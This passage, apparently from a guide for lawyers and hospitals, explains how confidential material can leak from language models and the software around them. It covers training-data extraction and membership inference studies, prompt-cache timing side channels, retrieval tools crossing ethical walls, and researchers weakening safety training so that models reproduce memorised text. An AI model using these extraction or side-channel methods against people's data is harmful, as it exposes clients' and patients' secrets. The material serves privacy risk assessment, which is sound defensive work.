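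An attacker can also try to extract training data without knowing how any document begins. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models for matches with their output. When prompted with an everyday sentence, the models produced a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs. When prompted with the opening of a training document, they did so in 9 to 14 per cent, although the matching text usually came from another document. With no prompt, the share ranged from 2 per cent for one pairing of model and training data to 41 per cent for another.

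Most of this unprompted text was boilerplate, such as software licences and web-page templates, but 6.6 per cent of one model's unprompted outputs contained a long run of text that occurred exactly once in the training data. These were base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots, so a commercial chatbot may behave quite differently.

Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which someone who already has a document tries to tell whether it was in the training set. This can still harm some clients. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on psychiatric records, confirming that a letter about a named person was among them reveals that the person was a patient. Wei and colleagues tested several methods on their largest model, scoring each by how often it ranked a document from the training set above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better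 than chance. The best method scored 0.57 on biographies inserted once, and several scored 1.0 on those inserted 256 times.

Successful extraction also shows that the document was in the training data, since a model can only memorise text it was trained on, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) points out. A failed attempt does not show that the document was absent, because the model may have been trained on it without memorising it, or may have memorised it but not reproduced it in response to that prompt.

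### How many tries it takes

A model chooses tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the secret on one attempt and not on the next. The chance p of producing a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the correct tokens before it. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies both formulas to a passage of 50 tokens.

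| Probability of each token | Chance of the whole passage in one try | Tries needed for at least even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | About 49,000 |

If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. A single test will probably miss it, but a simple script can send 135 prompts in minutes, which gives about an even chance of extracting the passage. At 0.8 per token, the attacker needs tens of thousands of attempts, which a provider could make impractical by limiting the number of queries.

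Many published tests generate only one output, choosing the most probable token at each step, and so can miss text the model would readily produce. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which a 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 36 tokens of a passage correctly, then ranked the right token second. The test therefore selected a wrong token, the output diverged from the original, and the result was recorded as a failure. With ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the entire passage, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

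Tests that count only exact copies miss some memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted near-verbatim output in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowing up to five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens out of 50. They treated a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it. Counting these near-copies as well raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent for one open model, OLMo 2 32B.

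When near matches were included, 1,606 more passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable from a 70-billion-parameter model. The model could not have produced 1,289 of these exactly, because some token in the original was never among the 40 candidates it could choose from. In one case, the model produced a near match more than three-quarters of the time. The difference was a space after a dash, which would not protect a client's confidential information.

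### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can complete "This agreement shall be governed by" without having been trained on the firm's agreement, so a tester who counts that completion as a leak raises a false alarm. To avoid this, the tester can run the same procedure on a control set of similar documents that were not in the training set. The model cannot have memorised those documents, so any matches show how much matching text it can produce by prediction alone.

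In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 passages dated after that data ended. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could have been prediction rather than memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rate for training passages fell to 0.74 per cent, but only one later passage matched, and it turned out to contain text from the training data.

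One published procedure fails this check. It searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. When Cooper and colleagues repeated it, it worked for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

A firm can build its own control set by choosing some memos at random and leaving them out of fine-tuning. It has to be careful with standard paragraphs, since a held-out memo may contain the same confidentiality notice as hundreds of memos in the training set. The model could have memorised the notice from any of those, and reproducing it would reveal nothing about any client.

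Controls also show that a model can memorise much more than anyone can extract in practice. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if a 70-billion-parameter model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations from older works. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the novel, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, a passage that only just met the standard would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. The 12.3 per cent figure is more useful to a client worried about next month's negotiation, although it applies to only one way of prompting, and someone may find a better one.

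The settlement memo needs yet another test, because almost all of its first 50 tokens might be guessable. A model could get the heading, the warning and "Our client will accept" right but then write the wrong sum, and it would score well on a test of matching words without revealing anything of value. But an attacker who supplies those words needs the model to produce only the sum, which is one or two tokens, far too few to register on the usual 50-token test.

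Savine describes exposure, a measure that suits short secrets better. The tester lists every possible value of the secret, ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and notes the rank of the true one. Exposure is log₂ of the number of possible values minus log₂ of that rank. If there are 1,024 possible settlement figures and the true one is $400,000, exposure is 10 if $400,000 ranks first and 1 if it ranks 512th.

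This test also needs a control, because a model given only the $900,000 demand might rank sums around half of it near the top. The test should therefore measure how far $400,000 rises in the ranking after the firm trains the model on the memo. The supplier's lawyers cannot make that comparison without the earlier version of the model, so they may not know whether they have found the real figure, but they can still offer $400,000 and see whether the client accepts.

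### The same secret in other words

The duty of confidentiality covers information however it is worded, so a model that advises the supplier to offer about $400,000 discloses the secret without quoting the memo. The search tool that Barmina and colleagues built would miss that answer because, as they acknowledge, it does not detect paraphrases. A search with such a tool that finds no matches is therefore weak evidence that a model has not leaked a client's confidential information.

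Allowing a few edits doesn't solve the problem, because a test that counts edits gives every token the same weight. "Our client will accept $500,000" is a near-verbatim match for the sentence in the memo, but it gets the secret wrong. In the discharge letter, one changed token could turn a suicide attempt into no suicide attempt.

Wei and colleagues tested whether models reveal personal details, which is closer to what a professional cares about. Models trained on several paraphrases of each biography, instead of exact copies, could still supply the details. When the attacker knew only the person's name and the biography had appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. Varied wording seems to have made the facts easier to retrieve in new contexts. That is worrying for client files, where letters, notes and emails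 restate the same facts in different words.

What a model reveals also depends on how someone asks. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under random usernames and tested whether the models connected each username with the personality shown in its messages. The models did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the right description from ten. When given the description instead, the best model picked the right username 34 per cent of the time for chats inserted 64 times. A tester who tried only the first question would have missed the leak. For the discharge letter, the equivalent of the second question would be to describe the illness, the town and the sister's drinking, and ask who the patient is.

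A firm that wants to test whether a model discloses a document's meaning therefore has to ask about the facts in many different ways, and have a person or another language model judge whether the answers reveal them. It should also ask the same questions of the version of the model from before fine-tuning. If $400,000 repeatedly appears only in the fine-tuned model's answers, the model has disclosed the secret, even if it never reproduces a sentence of the memo.

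## How much confidential material has been recovered from models?

Researchers have extracted real names, dates and medical details from models they had fine-tuned on hospital records. In most of these experiments the attacker already held part of the record, and in some a model that had never trained on the records did almost as well by guessing. Only one of the experiments below used legal text. The evidence on large commercial models mostly concerns published text or invented people.

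### Patient records

The most detailed count comes from a Yale study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They used another 3,000 records to decide when to stop training and to test accuracy. They left identifying details in the records to see how many the models would retain.

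They then gave each model the opening of a training record and checked how often its continuation matched the original for 30 tokens in a row. They ran the same test on the models before fine-tuning. The table gives the results for one of them, Llama 3 Instruct.

| Tokens of the record supplied | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match rate before fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.69% | 4.17% | 7.24% |
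| Match rate after fine-tuning | 2.29% | 3.89% | 17.26% | 23.82% | 28.17% |

Before fine-tuning, the model had no access to these records, so its 7.24 per cent presumably reflects stock phrases and repetition in hospital notes. Fine-tuning raised that figure by about 21 percentage points. But someone who holds 500 tokens of a discharge letter, about 375 words, may already have most of its important information. The 2.29 per cent for a short opening is closer to what an outsider could achieve.

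A run of 30 tokens may contain nothing sensitive, so Li and colleagues also searched 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama model for protected health information, the US term for details that identify a patient. Software flagged possible items, and the researchers checked each one by hand against the patient's notes. They confirmed 3,192 items: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places. That is about one item for every three outputs, though some outputs may have contained several.

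The total is less alarming than it looks. The paper's example of a name is a doctor's signature under a scan result, so the 901 names are not necessarily 901 patients. The researchers also report this count only for the fine-tuned model. Without a count from before fine-tuning, it is hard to tell how many of the dates and ages matched by chance.

On the other hand, the software looks only for standard identifiers, and a patient may care more about other details. Li and colleagues therefore read 200 outputs themselves, drawn at random from those that overlapped noticeably with the original record. They found 30 identifiers that the software had missed, although 23 of these were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 sensitive details of other kinds:

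| Type of detail | Number found |
| --- | --- |
| Which relative gave the medical history | 32 |
| Laboratory and clinical findings | 29 |
| Use of alcohol, drugs or tobacco | 19 |
| Names and locations of hospitals, or a doctor's name | 9 |
| Medication | 7 |
| Family trauma | 2 |

A filter for names and dates would leave in details such as the remark in the psychiatrist's discharge letter about the sister's drinking. The researchers chose outputs that resembled the records, and one output could contain several details, so the 98 details do not mean that half of all outputs reveal something sensitive.

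This kind of training has some benefit for a hospital, since the Llama model's first diagnosis was right 48.6 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 54.8 per cent afterwards. But the hospital cannot avoid memorisation just by stopping training when accuracy is highest. In the second Yale model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnosis was still improving. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the match rate was 7.53 per cent. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the match rate had risen to 11.61 per cent.

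How a model is trained can affect memorisation as much as the data does. Li and colleagues tested PMC-LLaMA, a published medical model that other researchers had fine-tuned on exam questions. Given 50 tokens, it matched the training text 18.2 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues did their own fine-tuning of the same model on the same questions, the rate was 3 per cent. They suspect the original developers trained for too long.

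### Names that the model never had to write

An experiment at a Munich hospital gave much lower figures. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. People's names appeared in the input records but never in the plans the models were trained to produce. Firms are often in a similar situation, wanting a model to learn a task for which the client's identity is irrelevant.

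The attacker in this test had the 50 tokens just before a name in the record and tried to get the model to supply the name. The main model, with 1 billion parameters, gave one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the attacker also knew the first letter of the name, correct answers rose from 25 to 91 in one training run, but the average over repeated runs was about 46, with wide variation. On a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, the model gave no correct names before or after fine-tuning when it chose the most probable token at each step.

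Szep and colleagues also counted outputs that contained any name from the dataset, even if it belonged to a different record. The fine-tuned model produced 1,604 of these, while the original model produced 1,940. The original model could not have been leaking these records. It was probably writing common German names, some of which happened to match, so the fine-tuned model's count alone is not good evidence of a leak. For a model with 3 billion parameters, however, the count rose from 945 to 4,803 after fine-tuning.

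After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model gave the true names a much higher probability than before, even though it rarely produced them, so a failed extraction did not mean that the model had retained nothing. The researchers also tried more elaborate prompts and concluded that their simple attack gives roughly a lower bound on what an attacker could extract.

The Yale and Munich figures measure different things. The Yale study counted any correct date, age, name or place in a long continuation, whereas the strictest Munich test required a particular name at a particular point. The Munich team also found that fine-tuning on real records could make a model produce fewer correct dates and postcodes. More than two-thirds of the Yale items were dates or ages, so the lack of a Yale count from before fine-tuning matters a good deal.

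### Starting from a name

An opposing party is unlikely to have the 50 tokens before a secret, but will certainly know the client's name. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested how much an attacker could recover using that name.

They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned each one to an invented person with an email address, date of birth and home city. They then extended each question into a longer conversation in which an assistant used these details, for example to edit an email to a doctor or draft a court filing. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these conversations. Unlike in Munich, the personal details appeared in the replies that the model was trained to write, which should make them easier to extract.

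The attacker uses the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens to build and rank a list of complete answers, such as city names. A city like Chicago may rank high for everybody, so the attacker also measures how probable each answer is after a phrase that names no one. An answer that becomes much more probable when the person's name appears is more likely to come from the training data.

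With this method, the supplier's lawyers could test a guess about the settlement memo without the earlier version of the model. They would compare the probability of $400,000 with and without the manufacturer's name, if the interface shows them probabilities.

The next table shows how often the correct answer was among the attacker's first 50 guesses when the attacker knew only the name. The city figures leave out New York and Los Angeles, which the original model guessed for almost everyone.

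| Detail sought | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address, medical data | 7.88% | 15.85% |
| Email address, legal data | 6.12% | 14.88% |
| Home city, medical data | 11.08% | 15.74% |
| Home city, legal data | 30.38% | 35.95% |
| Date of birth, medical data | 0.00% | 0.19% |
| Date of birth, legal data | 0.16% | 0.39% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the attacker's success with email addresses. Many addresses contain the owner's name, so the model could guess some of them even before fine-tuning. With only five guesses, the success rate for legal data rose from 1.82 to 5.12 per cent. Dates of birth were almost impossible to recover, probably because they are unrelated to the name and a single wrong digit counts as a failure.

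Knowing more about the person usually helped the attacker. In the medical data, an attacker who had the whole conversation with the personal details removed found the right city within 50 guesses 22.63 per cent of the time, compared with 8.03 per cent before fine-tuning. This is a realistic danger for a hospital that publishes or shares records with the names removed. In the legal data, however, an attacker with the same knowledge was slightly worse at finding email addresses within 50 guesses than one who had only the name.

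These are the only results here on legal material, and they leave out much of what a lawyer would worry about. Furukawa and Oprea measured the recovery of contact details, not of a client's strategy or lowest acceptable figure. Revealing a client's home city is harmless in most cases, but not if the client is hiding from a former partner. Furukawa and Oprea also built the data so that the same person's details recurred in several conversations.

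### Simply asking for the training data

A less informed attacker might just ask a model to repeat its training data. Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, using an 8-billion-parameter medical model they had fine-tuned on public exam questions. They asked it to repeat a training question word for word, or to list three training questions. They made 48 attempts with each request and got no exact copies.

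They then gave the model long openings of questions, some from the training set and some from a held-out set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the continuations scored 0.911 for similarity to the originals on training questions and 0.916 on held-out ones. Sheth and colleagues concluded that the model was completing predictable text rather than recalling its training data.

The paper's own count of exact copies shows a difference that average similarity hides, because a near miss scores almost as well as a perfect copy. The model completed 64.6 per cent of the training questions exactly, but only 40.2 per cent of those held out of training. With 48 questions in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. A second model, trained on partly encrypted text, showed a similar pattern, with 22.5 per cent against 12.4 per cent.

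The held-out questions were also a weak control. They came from a public collection, so the model may well have trained on some of them before the experiment, which would explain why it could complete so many. The experiment gives some reassurance that a stranger cannot get client files by asking for them outright, but much less that an attacker who has part of a document cannot get the rest. It used no patient records.

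### From experiments to commercial models

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained a model on the text they later tried to extract. A law firm or hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own files is in much the same position. The situation is different when a lawyer pastes one memo into a chatbot, because even if the provider later trained on it, the memo would be one document among trillions of tokens.

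Commercial models can also leak data after fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea repeated their medical experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could fine-tune and query only through Google's interface. It showed probabilities for just the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so they used a weaker version of the attack. An attacker who knew only a person's name could still find the right email address within 50 guesses 13.18 per cent of the time, up from 5.45 per cent before fine-tuning. For home cities, the rate rose from 2.91 to 8.09 per cent.

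An attacker needs access to the customer's fine-tuned model, which strangers do not normally have. At a law firm, the more likely attacker is a colleague on the other side of an ethical wall. A company that sells a fine-tuned model to the public takes a larger risk.

It is unclear whether larger models would leak more. In Furukawa and Oprea's tests on the Qwen family, an attacker had a short summary of a person's symptoms and five guesses at their email address. Fine-tuning lowered the attacker's success rate by 0.61 percentage points in the model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.78 points in the one with 7 billion and 13.84 points in the one with 14 billion. The Munich team found no such steady rise, and the largest commercial models are probably far bigger than any model in either study.

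Some companies build a medical model by continuing a model's training on a large collection of medical text before fine-tuning it. Li and colleagues tested one such model, Me-LLaMA, on MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified hospital records that was part of its training data. Given 50 tokens from a record, the model's output matched the following text for 30 tokens in a row 15.32 per cent of the time. Llama 2, without this extra training, did so 0.10 per cent of the time. The Llama 2 model was about half the size, but size alone could hardly explain a 150-fold difference.

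Extra training did not always have this effect. For abstracts of medical research papers, a model called Meditron scored 0.50 per cent and Llama 2 0.51 per cent. The researchers suspect that Llama 2 had already been trained on the abstracts.

Much of what models copy is harmless. Li and colleagues read 800 passages of 50 tokens that Meditron had reproduced from its training data. The same disclaimer from a medical website appeared in 192 of them, all among the 400 passages from clinical guidelines. Hospital notes also contain a lot of standard wording, which may account for some of the 15.32 per cent for MIMIC-III.

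Later training does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues compared the passages that Meditron reproduced before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Of the passages from public clinical guidelines that either version reproduced, both versions reproduced 87 per cent when given a 500-token opening and 72 per cent when given 50 tokens. For research abstracts, the overlap ranged from 50 to 76 per cent. The researchers did not run this comparison on patient records. If records behave similarly, a company that has trained a model on a patient's letter by mistake cannot count on further fine-tuning to erase it.

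Attackers can also extract text from a model's original training data without already knowing any of it. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model's next-token predictions often become very uncertain just before it starts reproducing memorised text, so they searched for meaningless inputs that would produce this uncertainty. They tried 500 such inputs on each model, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reproduced text from public training collections word for word in up to 22.2 per cent of cases.

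Researchers at first struggled to extract training text from models with safety training, so they weakened that training by fine-tuning the models on questions paired with the wrong answers. One version of Llama 3 then reproduced training text in up to 18.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for an earlier method. The models still held the memorised text, but safety training had mostly kept them from reproducing it.

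This attack is a minor threat to any particular client. It requires a copy of the model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models, and the attacker cannot choose what comes out. One of the paper's examples is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", which must appear on the internet thousands of times, whereas a client's memo might appear in the training data once.

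Attackers have had some success extracting training data from commercial models without access to the weights. Ko and colleagues cite work in which Nasr and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the models. *Extracting books from production language models* concerns published books. A popular book is much easier to extract than a private letter because many copies and quotations of it are online, and because the attacker can buy a copy and use its opening as a prompt. The attacker can also check the output against the book, whereas an attacker who extracts what looks like a psychiatrist's letter may have no way to tell whether the patient exists.

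None of these experiments recovered a real client's document from a commercial chatbot. The researchers used open models, fictional people or text that was already public. Confirming a real case would be hard because outsiders cannot inspect the training data, as a dispute between biologists and Anthropic showed in autumn 2026.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified a previously unknown group of enzymes by searching the genes of bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria. The enzyme system's layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), about 950 AI agents had searched a large DNA database, and the company did not know what the enzymes do. Anthropic said its scientists had given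 Claude only high-level direction.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the enzyme discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. The team had been studying the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Unpublished research is not a client's secret, but a client who gave a chatbot confidential material could similarly see something very like it come from the company that runs the chatbot.

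Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them.

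The two groups may have found the same thing independently. The enzymes exist in nature and their DNA is in databases that others can search, so a match is weaker evidence of a leak than it would be for a private document. Searching Claude's output for copied sentences would not settle the question either, because the resemblance is in the findings rather than the wording.

The date when the model's training data ended might settle part of the question. If the data for the version of Claude that ran the search ended before the Copenhagen team shared its work, the model could not have memorised it. If the data ended later, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training data certainly excluded the team's conversations. If that model also found the enzymes, memorisation would not be needed to explain the original result. If it did not, the result would be ambiguous, because a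 search by hundreds of agents can turn out differently each time.

Neither test would show whether an employee had read the conversations. To establish that, an investigator would need Anthropic's records of who opened them. Anthropic holds those records, the models and the training data, while the Copenhagen team can show only what it typed and when.

The manufacturer's lawyer would have the same difficulty if the supplier's opening offer were exactly $400,000. The lawyer could prove that the memo had gone into a chatbot, but the supplier could reply that $400,000 is a round number and a little under half of the $900,000 demand. The provider might truthfully say that it had never trained on the memo, but the client could not check this.

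## How can one client's material reach another user without being memorised?

The supplier could learn that the manufacturer will take $400,000 even if no model trains on the settlement memo, because the software around the model can also leak the memo. Companies have confirmed several such leaks from real users' accounts.

### Strangers' chats and an unlocked file store

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw titles from strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to open-source software that its servers used to fetch user data from a temporary store. The servers reused their connections to this store. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected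 type, the server showed it to the wrong person.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. OpenAI believed that extremely few of them actually had their data seen by someone else. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history. If a lawyer had pasted the memo into that message, the whole memo could have appeared there. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the software, added checks that data belonged to the user requesting it, and searched its logs to find and notify the people affected.

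A company that sells software to law firms can also expose client files through a simpler mistake that involves no language model. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) is a security researcher's account of such a flaw at Filevine, whose platform holds law firms' case files. On 27 October 2025 the researcher found a Filevine web page that never finished loading, read its code and worked out what request it was meant to send. The server responded to that request without requiring a login, and the response included a key with administrator access to a law firm's entire file store. A search of the store for "confidential" returned nearly 100,000 results. The researcher stopped there and told Filevine, which confirmed on 21 November that it had fixed the problem. The flaw affected one firm, through a system that was not part of Filevine's live service.

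### Shared links

When someone shares a chat, the chatbot company gives a copy its own web address, which anyone can open without logging in. The address is too long to guess, but search engines find pages using crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page. If someone posts the address on a public forum, a crawler can find the chat and the search engine can list it.

In 2025 ChatGPT also offered a box that users could tick to make a shared chat discoverable by search engines, and many ticked it without understanding the result. Fast Company magazine found nearly 4,500 such conversations, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying that the option gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Fortune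 (2025) described similar trouble at Meta's AI app and xAI's chatbot Grok.

Copies of the conversations remained online after OpenAI withdrew the option. In August, The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reported that OpenAI had scrubbed some 50,000 conversations, but that the investigative site Digital Digging could still reach more than 100,000. In one of them, a lawyer for an energy company asked how to pay an indigenous community in the Amazon as little as possible for its land, though Futurism cautions that this may have been someone testing the chatbot's limits. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported that a researcher later found more than 130,000 chats from several chatbots on the Internet Archive, which saves copies of public web pages.

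The same thing happened to users of Claude in July 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) recounts that more than 200 conversations reportedly appeared in search results, some said to contain clinical information and US Social Security numbers. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found plans for a clinical trial among documents made with Claude, and Schneier's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* mentions a therapy app and a dashboard that seemed to analyse medical bills. Anthropic replied that users choose whether to share, and that search engines find a link only after someone has put it where they can reach it. That is probably true, but the option was labelled "Anyone with a link", which a busy professional could easily take to mean "anyone I send the link to". The conversations soon disappeared from Google, but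 Nolan's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026) found that many of the links still worked.

A shared Claude link includes everything in the conversation up to the moment of sharing. If the manufacturer's lawyer sends the client a link to the finished negotiating plan, the client can also read the memo at the top of the chat.

### A leak that never leaves the firm

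Suppose the manufacturer's law firm also advises the supplier's parent company from behind an ethical wall, and has a retrieval tool. The tool cuts every document into passages and computes a list of numbers for each one, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. A lawyer on the parent company's team asks what small manufacturers usually accept in disputes over late deliveries. The tool computes a list for the question and finds the passages with the closest lists. One of them is the passage in the memo about a small manufacturer that is asking for $900,000 over late deliveries and will accept $400,000. The tool copies that passage into the prompt, and the model generates the answer that claimants asking for around $900,000 tend to settle for about $400,000.

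The firm has breached its duty to the manufacturer even if it runs all of this on its own servers, with a model that has never trained on a client file. In that case no outsider has seen anything, and the lawyer who asked may not know where the figure came from. Lawyers in one firm can usually discuss each other's clients, but the wall exists because the manufacturer has not agreed to let this team know its business. The team now has the number that the manufacturer most needs to keep from it, and even a lawyer who realises this and reports it cannot forget the number when advising the parent company.

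Asking the tool to give only averages would not reliably prevent this. Suppose it reports an average of $350,000 over five matters, including the memo's figure, and the lawyer worked on the other four, which settled for $200,000, $300,000, $350,000 and $500,000. The five figures must total $1,750,000 and the four known ones total $1,350,000, so the lawyer can work out that the memo's figure is $400,000.

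Permissions can fail here in several ways. The tool needs to read documents to index them, so a firm may give it an account that can open everything and rely on the tool to apply each user's restrictions later. If the tool applies them only to the list of sources under the answer, it hides the link to the memo but leaves the figure in the text. If it copies permissions from the document system once a week, a wall that goes up on Monday may not take effect until the weekend. Someone could also make the memo available to everyone by choosing the wrong setting. Vincent AI, a research assistant that vLex sells to law firms, lets users make a collection of documents visible to named people or to the whole organisation, according to PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*.

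In early 2026, a related fault affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and documents. Administrators can stop Copilot from processing emails labelled confidential, but ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise such emails if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. The problem came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft later sent out a corrected configuration worldwide. ITPro does not say how many customers were affected. A warning about the fault also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, according to TahawulTech, and the NHS told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information.

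Microsoft said nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see, since the emails were the user's own. If so, this was not a leak between users. It should still worry a firm that relies on labels to keep documents out of an assistant, because the label worked in some folders but not in others, and users had no obvious way to notice.

### Memory carried from one matter to the next

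A chatbot's memory feature can carry one client's information past an ethical wall even when only one lawyer is involved. After the lawyer works on the memo, the software might save a note that the user's manufacturing client will settle for $400,000. Three months later the same lawyer, now acting for a bank considering a loan to the manufacturer, asks the chatbot to draft a letter about the manufacturer's finances. The software adds the saved note to the prompt, and the draft values the claim against the supplier at $400,000. If the lawyer signs the letter without questioning that figure, the bank learns it.

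Nobody seems to have published a case of a memory feature carrying material from one legal matter into another, so the risk is inferred from how the feature works. Such a leak would be hard to notice, partly because the lawyer already knows the secret and is less likely than a stranger to be surprised by it in a draft. Turning memory off, or keeping a separate workspace for each matter, removes most of the risk.

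### Learning from a fast reply

The next route reveals much less and takes deliberate effort to use. Providers often keep a prompt cache, which stores the calculations already done on the opening of a prompt. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the servers reuse the stored work and reply sooner. When customers share a cache, one can send a guess, time the reply and learn whether another customer recently sent text with the same opening.

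Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. From one account they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent. From a second account they sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending, and timed the reply. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for completely new prompts. Eight providers were caching prompts, and seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated customers in at least one service. At OpenAI, this was the tool for turning passages into lists of numbers for search; its chat model shared a cache only within each customer organisation. OpenAI fixed the problem before the study came out, and at least five providers made changes.

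The weakness reappeared at gateways, companies that pass their customers' prompts on to many providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in late 2025. All three kept customers' caches separate when customers connected directly, but not when they connected through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one. Customers who supplied their own provider key had separate caches again. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings it tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. Measuring response times was often unnecessary, because many replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache.

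A legal software company could create the same weakness by sending every law firm's prompts through a single account. A law firm could also create it by using one account for both sides of an ethical wall. For that situation, Gu and colleagues suggest setting up separate organisations with the provider.

The supplier's lawyers would struggle to get the $400,000 figure this way. A guess matches only if they have every token before the figure, including any instructions the firm's software adds. Some systems also store the calculations in blocks of 16 tokens, so the guess may have to include the next few words as well. The stored calculations last between about five minutes and a day. Gu and colleagues could not extract other people's prompts in practice. On one live route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive tokens of a text they had planted, starting from an opening they knew.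 Those tokens carried 16 bits of information, enough to single out one of 65,536 possibilities. A settlement figure needs fewer bits than that, so the lawyers' obstacle would be knowing the rest of the memo.

The supplier's lawyers could more easily test for a document they already have, such as a long settlement letter they wrote. If the cache showed that someone else had just submitted it, they would know that the other side was working on the letter and which tool it was using. The confidentiality rule covers even this small disclosure.

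Delaying the fast replies so that they look slow does not work as a defence. Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that the requests waiting behind the guess also finish sooner, so an attacker can surround the guess with tiny requests and watch when those finish. On a test server running at up to half its capacity, one attempt was enough to tell almost every time whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that should not learn about each other. Sun and colleagues estimate that a gateway that shared only the public openings of prompts and separated everything after them would pay 1.7 to 2.5 per cent more. A law firm could reasonably insist on this separation at that price.

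### Instructions hidden in a document

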